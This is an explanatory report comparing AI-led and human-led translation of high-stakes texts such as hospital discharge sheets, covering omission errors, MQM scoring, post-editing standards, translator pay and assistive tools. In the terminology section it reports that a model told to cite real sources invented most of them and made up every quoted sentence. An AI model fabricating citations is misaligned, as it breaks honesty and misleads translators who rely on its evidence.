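# Human oversight of language-model translation in high-stakes texts: AI-led and human-led work compared

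## Two ways to divide translation work between a person and a language model

A translation is high-stakes if an error in it can harm someone's health, rights, liberty or access to a service. Examples include discharge sheets, court summonses, asylum forms and benefit letters. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate such texts in seconds. *AI in specialised translation* (Cantos-Gómez, 2025) reports that the major translation platforms and international organisations that use these models have built human checks into the process. In some cases the model writes the whole translation and a person checks it, while in others a translator writes it and uses the model for particular tasks.

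A hospital discharge sheet illustrates the difference. About 8% of people in the United States have limited English, and *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) lists medication errors and unnecessary return visits among the results of miscommunication at discharge. Suppose the patient reads Spanish and the English sheet (the source text) says, "Take one 5 mg warfarin tablet each evening. Do not take ibuprofen for pain." Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A correct translation (the target text) of the warning is "No tome ibuprofeno para el dolor." If the word "No" is left out, the sentence is still correct Spanish, but it means "Take ibuprofen for pain."

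In the AI-led mode, a staff member gives the English sheet to the model, which returns a complete Spanish translation. A bilingual reviewer compares the two, corrects any errors and approves the result. If the model has dropped the "No", the reviewer has to notice that a two-letter word is missing from a sentence that still reads well, or the patient will go home with an instruction to take ibuprofen.

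In the human-led mode, a translator reads the English and writes the Spanish. The translator might ask the model for the usual Spanish name of a drug, or let it fill in the hospital's standard paragraph on when to call a doctor. At the end, the translator might have the model list every drug, dose and prohibition in both texts and report any mismatch. The translator can also accidentally leave out a "No", but the model's check is another chance to find the translator's mistake.

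### Four questions that separate the modes

| Question | AI-led mode | Human-led mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the first draft? | The model | The translator |
| Who decides where attention goes? | The reviewer, but within a finished draft, and sometimes steered by software that marks doubtful words | The translator, who also picks the tasks for the model |
| Who must act to stop an error? | The reviewer, who has to notice the model's error and change it | For a model's error, nobody: it stays out unless the translator accepts it. For the translator's own error, the translator or a second reader |
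| Who signs? | A person who checked the text | The person who wrote the text |

"Led" refers to who produces the text, not who has authority over it. In the AI-led mode, a human reviewer supervises the model and can correct the draft, reject it or refuse to release it.

The main practical difference is who must act. If the reviewer is tired, the AI-led process still produces a complete and presentable Spanish sheet, with the model's errors in it, whereas a tired translator in the human-led process produces a sheet that is late or contains the translator's own errors. The catch rate, the share of critical errors that someone finds and fixes, is therefore decisive in the AI-led mode but not in the human-led one. The signature also matters, though what it commits a person to depends on the country and the document.

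Outside translation, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*. In one of their examples, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury. An AI system flags the diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or explains why treating the pain takes priority. The physician was treating the patient before the system existed and could continue without it. This suggests a test for translation, which is whether the work could continue without the model. In the human-led mode the translator could continue, though more slowly, while in the AI-led mode the reviewer would have nothing to review.

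Real workflows can be hard to classify. If a translator opens a file in which the model has already filled every sentence and then corrects it, the work is AI-led, because the model wrote the draft and its errors stay in unless the translator fixes them. A translator who writes the sensitive parts and lets the model do the hospital's address block is doing human-led work with a small AI-led part. Natarajan and colleagues expect this kind of nesting, in which well-defined subtasks suit automation with human correction while the wider task still needs a person in control. If the translator accepts every suggestion, human-led work becomes AI-led, possibly without anyone else knowing. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists such over-reliance as a main risk of systems in which the human keeps the final decision.

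### The tools and the checks

Translators used software long before language models, and some of the vocabulary dates from then. A translation tool cuts a text into segments, usually sentences or fragments such as headings. A translation memory is a database of old segments paired with their translations, so when the warfarin sentence appears again, the tool can offer the Spanish version that a translator chose last year. A termbase stores terms with their equivalents in other languages. These definitions follow *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary hosted by the web standards body W3C.

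A translation memory returns a stored sentence, whereas a language model composes a new one each time and may word it differently. Cantos-Gómez gives the example of "acid reflux", which a Spanish medical text should render as *reflujo ácido* throughout but which a model may change to *ácido gástrico retrógrado* partway through. For repeated passages in a high-stakes text, a well-kept memory therefore offers consistency that a model's fluency can't replace, provided that someone has checked the stored sentences.

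Post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation against the source text, is easy to confuse with revision, in which a second person checks a finished translation against the source. Both involve comparing two texts side by side. But when a reviser checks a human translation, the translator has already worked through the source, while a post-editor may be the only person who compares the two texts.

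W3C also distinguishes the reviser from the reviewer, who reads only the target text to judge whether it is right for its subject. (In everyday usage, "reviewer" often means anyone who checks a translation.) Reading the target alone can catch some errors. A Spanish-speaking nurse who sees warfarin and "Tome ibuprofeno" on the same sheet may well notice a problem, because the combination makes no clinical sense. The same nurse would probably miss a "5 mg" that had become "2 mg" in translation, since warfarin doses differ from patient to patient and both look ordinary.

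### Errors in fluent text

The weaknesses of machine translation used to be easy to see. The rule-based systems of the 1950s to 1970s relied on bilingual dictionaries and hand-written grammar, and failed on sentences that did not fit the rules. Statistical systems, which learned the likely translations of phrases from large collections of translated text, dominated from the 1980s to the 2000s and often produced disjointed wording. Neural systems took over in the mid-2010s and translated whole sentences far more smoothly. Language models followed in the early 2020s. Cantos-Gómez, who traces this history, lists inconsistent terms and plausible but invented content among the remaining weaknesses.

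When a mistranslation reads smoothly, the reviewer has no garbled sentence to prompt a check against the original. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) collected mistranslated Arabic posts about mental health and described the content that neural systems invent as "remarkably fluent". *M^2PO* (2025) describes two errors that language models in particular make, hallucination (content with no basis in the source) and omission (source content missing from the translation), and notes that fluency often masks both.

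Omission is the harder of the two for a reviewer to catch, because the missing text leaves nothing on the page to look at. Under the annotation rules in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators highlight an addition only in the target text and an omission only in the source text. So someone who reads only the Spanish sheet, however carefully, can at best suspect an omission from the context.

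Newer models make fewer such errors, but the gap between models is wide. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) reports an audit of translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Omission or truncation was the most common category of major error; others included confusion over who does what to whom, additions and reversed negation. The audit attributes 48 omissions and 13 negation errors to Grok 4.3, but only nine major errors of all kinds to GPT-5.5. These counts should not be applied to discharge sheets, which are very different from ancient scripture. The pattern of severity is more suggestive, because omissions and negation errors made up a larger share of major errors than of minor ones.

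A fluent translation can also be wrong even when it omits nothing. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics* examined AI translations of a standard health questionnaire in which the heading "Self-care" means washing and dressing oneself. The AI sometimes translated it into French as *Soins auto-administrés*, roughly "self-administered medical care". *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) found that quality also varied by language. AI was close to professional translation on some measures for Spanish, but consistently worse for Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

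### How evaluators grade errors

Evaluators have long distinguished adequacy, which is how fully a translation conveys the meaning of the source, from fluency, which is how well-formed its language is. "Tome ibuprofeno para el dolor" is fluent but inadequate as a translation of the warning.

The most widely used finer scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out its current version. An evaluator marks each error and gives it a type and a severity. The types fall under seven broad dimensions, of which accuracy (close to what others call adequacy) contains mistranslation, omission and addition. There are usually four severities:

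- **Neutral:** a matter of preference, or a fault that is not the translator's. Penalty 0.
- **Minor:** limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is. Penalty 1.
- **Major:** a serious effect, for instance through a significant change of meaning. Penalty 5.
- **Critical:** the error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. Penalty 25.

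The evaluator multiplies each penalty by a weight for the error type, adds up the results and divides by the number of words. With all weights at 1, the basic score is

score = 100 − 100 × (total penalty ÷ number of words).

Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might set the pass mark at 99.5, or five penalty points per thousand words. If a 10,000-word file of patient information has a single error, the lost "No", its total penalty is 25 points and its score is 99.75. The file passes the legal threshold even though it tells patients on warfarin to take ibuprofen. An average score is therefore a poor guide to whether a high-stakes text is safe to hand out, which is why many quality systems automatically fail a text for one critical error, whatever its score.

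Automatic scores can also miss critical errors. Some common ones count the words that a translation shares with a correct reference version. "Tome ibuprofeno para el dolor" ("Take ibuprofen for pain") scores very well because it lacks only the word "No", while a safe paraphrase such as "Evite el ibuprofeno si tiene dolor" ("Avoid ibuprofen if you have pain") scores worse. Saadany and colleagues found that commonly used quality metrics did not penalise critical errors in their Arabic data.

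Deciding whether an error is critical partly means judging how readers will understand it. In the French questionnaire, the line about washing and dressing under the badly translated heading was often correct, so many patients may have understood anyway. A similar error on a consent form could mislead someone about what they had agreed to. Trained linguists disagree about an error's boundaries, type and severity, which Lommel and colleagues attribute to language itself rather than to any failing of the linguists. They recommend judging larger samples. That helps in rating a supplier but is of little use to a reviewer who has to decide about one doubtful sentence in a discharge sheet.

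Studies also define critical errors differently. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tests whether language models can detect critical errors, framed as a yes-or-no question of whether a translation introduces a meaning-critical error or keeps the intended meaning. The paper describes such errors as mistranslations that invert the intent of the source, distort its facts or embed social bias. The lost "No" is a critical error under any definition, but the paper's basic prompt asks the model to flag any "major error (meaning shift, omission, or inaccuracy)", which includes many errors that are not critical under MQM. The narrower sense, an error that changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm, is the useful one for comparing the two modes.

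### The quarrel over "human in the loop"

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both AI-led and human-led work, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart. Cantos-Gómez applies it to translators who work "in collaboration with AI systems", which could mean almost any arrangement. Brewster and colleagues used it for post-editing in a 2025 study of discharge instructions. Natarajan and colleagues would reserve it for systems in which the AI leads and people correct it, and they propose "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which a person decides and the AI assists. They argue that many systems now called "human in the loop" are actually "AI-in-the-loop".

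Translation scholars have a different complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, rewrites Brewster and colleagues' wording as "post-editing" because, he says, the phrase "dehumanises the user". He makes this remark in parentheses and does not develop it there. "User" in his review includes translators, clinicians and patients. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2026) give a fuller version of the complaint in *Human-Centered AI Language Technology (HCAILT)*. They describe the phrase as a consolation that developers offer to translators, and as a grudging acceptance of human control in a process the developers would ideally automate fully.

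This seems fair as a point about status, because the phrase puts the loop first and adds the human to it. The proposed replacement, "post-editing", describes well what the person does in the AI-led mode, but it does not fit a translator who writes the text and consults a model.

Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien base their framework on three goals from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Reliability means that the system consistently gives accurate and suitable output across languages and tasks. Safety culture concerns whether the leaders of the organisation around the system take failure seriously, train staff for it, report it and have someone review it. Trustworthiness concerns whether users have good reason to rely on the output, which is different from how much they trust it. Shneiderman also holds that a system can combine high automation with high human control, so on this view a hospital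 need not choose between them.

The framework does not settle which mode to use, and nobody has yet tested it in practice. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien offer a demonstration in which an Irish holidaymaker with chest pain receives written medical information in a Spanish emergency department. The software translates the document using a vetted medical knowledge base, gives the translation a traffic-light score and then rewrites it in plain language. If the document is not medical, the software stops and recommends a human.

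This system is firmly AI-led when judged by the four questions. The model writes the draft, the colours direct attention, and nobody signs the translation. The person who must act on a bad translation is a patient who cannot properly read the original. The score is also calculated before the plain-language step, so it does not cover the version the patient reads. The system may still be better than the alternatives when no interpreter is available. But Briva-Iglesias sets a harder standard in his review, asking whether people are "genuinely positioned to detect and correct consequential failure" or only symbolically present. Neither the holidaymaker nor a hospital reviewer who receives the Spanish sheet without the English one is in a position to do this.

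## AI-led work: the model translates and a person reviews

Other people and at least one model have shaped the Spanish discharge sheet before a reviewer opens it, and the reviewer can't see some of their mistakes. In its fullest form, AI-led work has seven steps. Someone prepares the source text, someone instructs the model, the model writes a draft, a second model run corrects the draft, a person reviews the result, someone checks the finished file, and someone signs it off. Many organisations skip steps. For example, an employee might paste the English sheet into a chatbot and give the Spanish output straight to a bilingual colleague for review.

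ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, is the closest thing to an official description of the process. ISO (2017) wrote it with older translation systems in mind. In September 2026 the German standards body DIN (2026) published a draft of the next edition, which covers all "non-human translation output" and has an annex on generative AI and language models.

### From source text to draft

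Someone has to decide whether a model should translate the text. The draft standard puts this suitability check at the start of the process and covers it in the longest annex, which includes a table of questions. In *ISO 18587*, an article for the trade body ATC, Crossley says the new material helps project managers make this decision.

The person who prepares the source then expands abbreviations, corrects typing errors and splits long sentences so that the model is less likely to misread the text. Some organisations write from the start in a controlled language, which ISO defines as a subset of a language with a restricted grammar and dictionary, meant to reduce ambiguity. On a discharge sheet, a doctor's "warf 5 mg qPM" might become "Take one 5 mg warfarin tablet each evening." An error at this stage is very hard to catch later, because everyone who checks the translation compares it with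 the prepared text. If the preparer typed "each morning" by mistake, the Spanish translation would have *cada mañana* and its reviewer would see a perfect match, as would the reviewers of every other language.

The next step is to write the prompt, which typically combines the source text with a glossary, a style guide and some earlier translations as examples. The quality of the translation depends on the quality of these materials. A hospital's glossary might sensibly translate "discharge" as *alta*, meaning release from hospital, but the model might then use *alta* in a sentence about discharge from a wound, where the Spanish should be *secreción*. The reviewer may hesitate to change a word that follows the approved glossary.

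The model writes a complete translation from the prepared text and the prompt. If a "No" is lost, it usually happens at this step. If the software sends the text one segment at a time, the model may also lack the neighbouring sentence that shows which kind of discharge the writer meant.

### The automatic correction pass

Many systems now run the draft through a model again before a person sees it, a step called automatic post-editing. The model receives the source and the draft and returns a corrected draft. This costs little and can remove errors that the reviewer would otherwise have to find, but it is difficult to determine what to leave alone. The *LangMark* dataset, made for testing such systems, contains both segments that need changes and segments best left as they are. *LangMark* (2025) reports that a model making a few very accurate edits can outscore one that finds more problems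 but fixes them differently from a human.

Without firm instructions, a capable model may rewrite nearly everything. *In the Blind* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 draft translations, each picked automatically as the best of several candidates, along with their quality scores. With the first prompt, the model rewrote 99.5% of the documents, and a measure of how much key content survived fell from 0.863 in the drafts to 0.839. A second prompt also marked words that looked doubtful, and the measure fell slightly further, to 0.834, apparently because the marks led the model to change things that were right. Both prompts did fix most of the worst failures, which were 154 drafts in the wrong language. Only 21 remained so after the first prompt and 24 after the second. With a third prompt, which told the model to make minimal edits and treat the scores as rough hints, the measure rose to 0.911, higher than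 in the drafts.

Other models also edit human translations heavily. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had six openly available language models edit professional translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties. The models changed 87% to 99% of the segments, whereas human editors had changed roughly half. Only the largest Gemma 4 model improved the translations' average score on an automatic quality measure. The models tended to rewrite idiomatic phrasing more than literal phrasing, and human editors did the opposite, but both tendencies were weak. The texts were news, fiction, social media and speech transcripts, so the exact rates may not hold for medical forms.

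Models don't always over-edit. The models in *LangMark*, which had twenty examples in their prompts, made fewer changes than human linguists did. Systems can also edit too little. *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of English-to-Sinhala correction, found one model that mostly copied the draft whatever kind of error it contained, and another, NLLB, that edited indiscriminately. The AI company Cohere tries to avoid both problems in training by keeping only examples in which an automatic scorer rated the corrected version above the draft (*North Small Translate*, 2026).

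Professional translators can prefer automatic corrections to human ones. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked three translators to rank versions of 886 English–Korean segments, with 1 as the best rank. Automatic corrections by GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.39, or 2.22 when the model also had the whole document, against 2.58 for human post-editing. However, most of the models' edits were paraphrases, and a preference ranking doesn't measure whether a dose or a negation was translated correctly. Access to the whole document made no statistically significant difference, which is a drawback if the model is meant to catch a drug appearing under two different names on the same sheet.

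*Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) had seven models recheck 4,031 English–German segments that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had corrected. Two of the models flagged only about 5% of the segments as still containing errors, but Sonnet 4.5 flagged 31.8% of its own corrections. The paper concludes that one round of correction is probably enough for most segments. But because the rates differed sixfold, if a hospital has a model recheck a corrected text, a clean result may only mean that the model flags few errors.

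### The Welocalize study

Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, tested automatic correction on commercial work. Both work for Welocalize, the translation company whose system they evaluated, so they have an interest in the result, but they report where the system did badly.

They compared five ways of translating from English into ten languages. Two were ordinary machine translation, from Google Translate and DeepL. In the third, a language model translated directly, drawing on style guides and earlier human-reviewed translations. The last two used Welocalize's correction pass, in which the same language model, with the same materials, edits an existing draft. The draft came from Google Translate in one version and from the company's usual production mix of translation memory and machine translation in the other.

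Automatic scoring covered 71,262 segments, or about 554,000 words, in five domains: products and services, products, marketing, customer support and medical devices. Sixty professional translators, half of them medical-device specialists, then judged a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system produced which version. They marked errors by type and severity and ranked the versions, with ties allowed.

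| Method | Share of its rankings in first place | Share of all errors found | Share of major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, then AI correction | 57% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Usual production mix, then AI correction | 47% | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Google Translate alone | 44% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Language model translating directly | 41% | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| DeepL alone | 38% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

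Correcting Google's output removed about a third of its major and critical errors. It also nearly halved the editing needed to match the human-edited version, from a score of 0.21 to 0.12. The published percentages imply that terminology errors fell by about 40%, but accuracy errors by less than 20%. A correction pass given approved terms and style rules seems better at enforcing them than at recovering lost meaning.

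The same percentages imply that correction also more than quadrupled the number of design errors, which concern matters such as formatting and were rare in Google's output.

More worryingly, the production mix had a larger share of major and critical errors than Google Translate alone, even with the correction pass. Nunziatini and Speroni suspect the translation memory. When a new sentence closely resembles a stored one, the tool offers the old translation as a near match. The threshold in this study was 75% similarity. Near matches made up 19% of the segments but accounted for 33% of the severe errors. For example, the memory might hold "Take one 2 mg warfarin tablet each evening" when the new sheet has 5 mg. The stored Spanish correctly translates the old sentence, so the only error is the dose. The correcting model has to correct that one digit, but Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that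 it may instead preserve or even amplify such faults.

Medical devices had the highest rate of severe errors. Assessors marked an average of 0.33 major or critical errors per segment for Google Translate alone. Correction cut this to 0.22, but the production mix stayed at 0.33. These figures are a rough guide because medical devices made up only 3% of the segments and device documentation differs from patient instructions.

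The comparison is unequal because Google Translate and DeepL had no access to the company's style guides and past translations. But the language model that translated directly had both and still did about as well as Google Translate, so those materials can't explain the whole gain. The study used a single, unnamed language model. It also compared translations before review and did not measure which errors a reviewer would have caught. The results suggest that an automatic pass may leave a hospital's reviewer with fewer errors to find, provided that the hospital handles near matches separately.

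### Review, final check and sign-off

The reviewer receives the source and the corrected draft, and has to produce a text fit for use. ISO points out that post-editing involves three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. For each sentence, the reviewer reads the English and the Spanish, then decides whether they mean the same and whether to change anything. In a good draft, almost no sentences need changing, so the reviewer mostly confirms one after another at reading speed. The occasional sentence that needs a translator's full attention looks just like the others.

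The reviewer also has to avoid making changes that are only a matter of preference. *Confident but Wrong* sorts edits into corrections of accuracy, corrections of fluency, and preferences of style or register, where the original was already correct and well formed. Changing *cada noche* to *por las noches* in the warfarin sentence is a preference. It takes time that could have gone to checking the next dose, and retyping a sentence can introduce a new mistake. The line between correction and preference isn't always clear, since accurate wording is still at fault if a frightened patient can't follow it. A workable rule is that the reviewer should be able to name the harm or misunderstanding that a change prevents.

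Review can therefore fail because the reviewer either misses an error or adds one. Researchers have run separate experiments on how often reviewers miss serious errors.

The final check compares the edited file with the client's instructions. ISO calls this verification and defines it as the project manager's confirmation that the specifications have been met. A project manager who reads no Spanish can confirm that the file is complete, in the right language and correctly laid out, but not that the "No" is there. Only revision against the source would catch its omission. The 2017 standard has no separate clause on revision between the post-editor's tasks and verification, but the 2026 draft adds one.

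At sign-off, a person approves the checked translation for the hospital to give to patients. This step goes wrong when the person signing wrongly believes that someone else has compared the translation with the original. A record of who did what helps to prevent this, and Briva-Iglesias cites work that lists auditability and clear responsibility among the requirements for safe use in hospitals.

### How much the person reads

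"A person reviews every translation" can describe at least five arrangements, which differ in how much text the person actually compares with the source.

| Grade of supervision | What the person reads | What stays unread |
|---|---|---|
| Full post-editing | Every sentence in both languages | Nothing, if the reviewer keeps to it |
| Light post-editing | The whole target text, and the source where something is unclear | Often, the source of sentences that read well |
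| Flagged sentences only | Sentences that software marks as doubtful | Everything the software does not mark |
| Spot checks | A sample of documents or passages | Everything outside the sample |
| Approval without editing | At most, the target text | The source, and sometimes the target too |

ISO defines full post-editing as editing to obtain a product comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing as editing to obtain "a merely comprehensible text". The 2017 standard sets requirements only for full post-editing and covers light post-editing in an annex. Crossley reports that under the revision, the customer's specifications guide which level applies.

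Light post-editing suits high-stakes texts badly. A post-editor asked only for a comprehensible text has no reason to pause at "Tome ibuprofeno para el dolor", which is perfectly comprehensible, and may never check it against the English. Light post-editing makes more sense when someone needs only the gist of a text, such as a long foreign-language record that a clinician is searching for one test result, as long as a proper translation of the relevant passage follows.

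Reviewing only the sentences that software flags saves more time, but the review then depends on the software flagging the right ones. If it flags one sentence in five, no one compares the other four with the source before the translation goes out. The flags usually come from quality estimation, which varies in accuracy.

Spot checks can show that a system is doing badly overall, but they are weak protection against rare errors. Suppose a hospital produces 200 translated sheets in a month, two of them contain a critical error, and a reviewer checks 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains neither bad sheet is (180 × 179) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 81%. Even if the reviewer finds one, the patient who received the other may already have gone home. Sampling is better for deciding whether to keep using a system than for protecting the person who receives a particular sheet.

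In approval without editing, a person releases the text but does not work on it. A ward manager who knows no Spanish and clicks "approve" is an extreme case, but a bilingual nurse who skims the Spanish between patients does little more. The software may record both as human review. To find out which grade of review it is getting, an organisation would have to check how long reviewers spend on each document and whether they have the source open.

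### Pay and time

A client can require full post-editing but pay only enough for something closer to light post-editing. In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025 and received 370 valid responses. Law and medicine were the most common specialisations. In Belgium, agencies supplied most post-editing work and usually paid by the word, at an average of €0.06 for post-editing and €0.10 for translation. At these rates, a post-editor must process two-thirds more words per hour to earn the same as a translator.

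Under this arrangement, a reviewer who spends ten minutes confirming a drug name against the source and a pharmacy database, and changes nothing, earns no more than one who glances at it. Freelancers in both countries clearly preferred hourly rates for post-editing because these reflect the quality of the machine output. Some Swiss translators had obtained hourly rates. They mostly charged by the hour when working for direct clients, at an average of about €99, though Swiss rates are generally higher.

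Agencies also pay less for text that the translation tool matches to its memory. In Belgium, they applied this discount in 81% of the per-word post-editing arrangements that respondents described. In the Welocalize study, near matches had more than their share of severe errors. The two studies cover different companies and countries, but if the pattern is general, post-editors earn least for checking some of the riskiest sentences.

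In *Translators’ Work-Related Quality of Life*, Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 381 members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting in summer 2024, with healthcare as the largest specialisation. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I enjoy doing post-editing work" averaged 2.36. Translators who did more post-editing felt less control over their work, used their skills less and were less likely to think their pay was fair. They were also more positive about translation technology, so dislike of the tools doesn't seem to explain this. The survey can't establish cause, because translators with little bargaining power may both receive more post-editing and feel worse about their work.

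The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Sakamoto and colleagues describe tighter deadlines as a widely reported problem, but their survey did not link stress to the amount of post-editing. Per-word pay is a clearer source of pressure, because freelancers earn more per hour if they read faster.

More translators are likely to be in this position. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025 for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many had clients who insisted on AI tools. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it and 17.8% were undecided.

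Hospitals and courts would presumably want their most experienced translators to review high-stakes drafts. But in the British survey, willingness to take on post-editing began to decline after about ten years in the profession. Willingness was lowest among Fellows of the Institute, at 1.97 out of 5, compared with 3.00 among its most junior members.

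## Human-led work: the translator decides and the model assists

A translator who starts from the English discharge sheet has to work out what each sentence means before writing it in Spanish. Translators usually read the whole sheet, settle the difficult terms, translate it sentence by sentence and check the translation against the English. A second person then revises the translation if the budget allows. A language model can help at each step while the translator keeps control of the draft.

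Translators seem to prefer making the decisions themselves, with a model's help. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports interviews with 19 professionals working across 11 languages. They were cautious about adopting new tools, and several thought machine translation and language models were intruding on the human side of the work, including verification. The paper recommends tools that assist translators over tools that automate translation.

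| Task | Who starts it | Who accepts the result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of stored translations | The software, when a new sentence resembles an old one | The translator, who inserts the match and edits it | An old dose in an otherwise correct sentence |
| Terminology search | The translator, who asks about a term | The translator, after looking it up elsewhere | A plausible term that specialists do not use |
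| Alternative wordings | The translator, who selects a phrase | The translator, who picks one or none | A smoother phrase with a slightly different meaning |
| Completion of a sentence | The software, while the translator types | The translator, usually with one keystroke | A likely ending that the source does not have |
| Checks for omissions, numbers and consistency | The translator, once a draft exists | The translator, who rules on each alert | A missed error, or so many false alerts that the translator stops reading them |

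The software shows stored matches and completions without being asked, so the translator may read its sentence before thinking of their own. This affects how long the work stays human-led.

### Stored sentences and terms

Translation memories are the oldest of these aids, and a Belgian project tested one on medical texts. *Technology for Large-Scale Translation of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Van de Velde, Macken and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of translating guidelines for family doctors from English into Dutch, with 30 new and 30 updated guidelines randomly divided among them. In the first, a junior translator without medical training used a translation memory of about 75,000 segments and a termbase of about 5,000 terms. In the second, the same translator worked without either. In the third, an experienced medical translator also worked without them. Both translators could consult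 Google Translate throughout, and a medical proofreader corrected every text without knowing how it had been produced.

The memory saved time on updated guidelines. Translation and proofreading together took 152 minutes per 1,000 words with it and 210 without, though the estimate of the saving is loose (95% confidence interval: 2 to 115 minutes). On new guidelines there was no real difference, with times of 44 and 46 minutes. A different junior did each half of the experiment, so the times for new and updated texts can't be compared.

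The memory and termbase did not improve quality. On a score that rises with the amount of correction needed, the juniors' new guidelines scored 10.3 with the software and 9.5 without it, while the experienced translator's scored 3.7. A third of the proofreader's corrections were to terminology, and the termbase did not reduce these. There were only three translators, so personal working habits may explain some of these results. Still, subject knowledge seems to have mattered more for accuracy than the database.

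A language model can answer questions about terms that no termbase covers. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler, 2026) tested four models by asking for the French equivalents of 160 English terms, half from the earth sciences and half from language technology. A professional translator judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best single result, but no model was reliable enough to replace searching a corpus of real texts from the field.

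Many of the wrong answers were still useful. A model translated "mineral assemblage" as *assemblage minéral*, and a translator who searches a corpus for those two words soon finds the usual term, *assemblage minéralogique*. Other answers would have misled the translator, such as one model's use of *recyclage*, which means recycling, for the "cycling" of volatile elements in the Earth.

The models' stated confidence did little to distinguish these cases, because it often stayed high when the answer was wrong. Minder and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 to support each term with a scientific source and a sentence from it, and not to invent either. Most of the sources did not exist in the form given, and all the sentences were made up. Newer models may invent less, but a translator who asks for the Spanish name of a drug should still check the answer in a drug database, and should not count a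 citation from the model as evidence until someone has opened the source.

### Completions and alternative wordings

Researchers began building interactive translation systems in the 1990s. The translator types the start of a sentence and the software proposes the rest. If the translator types something different, the software keeps those words and predicts a new ending. *Synslator* (2023) describes a system that can predict an ending from as little as part of a word and shows up to three alternative translations in a box under the sentence.

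The model has to continue from what the translator has already typed, so it can't drop the "No" from "No tome" ("Do not take"). But its suggestion for the rest of the sentence can still be wrong. After "Tome una pastilla de warfarina de" ("Take one warfarin tablet of"), a model trained on many sheets with 2 mg tablets may suggest "2 mg" when the English source has 5 mg, and the translator can accept the error with the same keystroke as a correct suggestion.

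Synslator's post-editing screen also shows a complete machine translation before the translator types anything, so the work is AI-led no matter how responsive the software is afterwards.

The thesis *Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation* (2024) cites older experiments that found post-editing faster than completion, although completion could give better translations when the underlying system was good. It also includes a survey of users about word-by-word suggestions. One respondent complained of losing time working out whether a suggestion was valid in context. Another found the feature useful "as long as it's seen as a suggestion" and the software does not insert suggestions where the translator is typing.

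Asking for alternative wordings has a different risk, because changing a sentence's politeness can also change its meaning. For example, a translator might find "No tome ibuprofeno para el dolor" too blunt and ask for something gentler. "Es preferible no tomar ibuprofeno para el dolor" is courteous and fluent, but it turns the prohibition into advice, since it means that it is preferable not to take ibuprofen.

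### CHORUS: seven assistants with separate jobs

Such shifts are hard to see in a chat window, because the chatbot usually returns a whole new sentence. For *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six professional translators, including specialists in medical and government texts, about the AI tools they used. All six relied mainly on general chatbots for everyday AI help. One said of the chatbot's rewrites, "I cannot tell if it is fixing terminology or just changing the style", and ended up rechecking everything.

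A rewrite of the warfarin sentence may correct one term, but the translator then has to check the drug, dose, time of day and instruction again, since any of them could have changed. The interviewees also complained that they had to keep repeating their preferences, for instance that one passage was settled and only the text around it could change. They said they got little help in explaining their decisions to clients and supervisors.

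CHORUS, the system that Wang and colleagues built in response, splits the assistance among seven agents, which are instances of a language model with separate instructions. Each deals with one dimension of quality, adapted from the MQM error types:

- accuracy
- terminology
- fluency
- style
- suitability for the audience
- local conventions, such as date formats
- design and markup, such as line breaks and placeholders

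The screen shows each agent's proposed changes as word-level differences from the current draft of the sentence. When the translator edits the draft, the software recalculates the differences so that no suggestion refers to an outdated version. It also ranks the agents, moving those that match the translator's current focus to the top.

The system records the translator's edits and estimates the effort behind each from pauses, keystrokes and repeated attempts, along with a language model's guess at the translator's stress. It adds the five edits with the highest estimated effort to the agents' later prompts as examples. A separate panel charts which dimensions the translator has been working on and which have had little attention.

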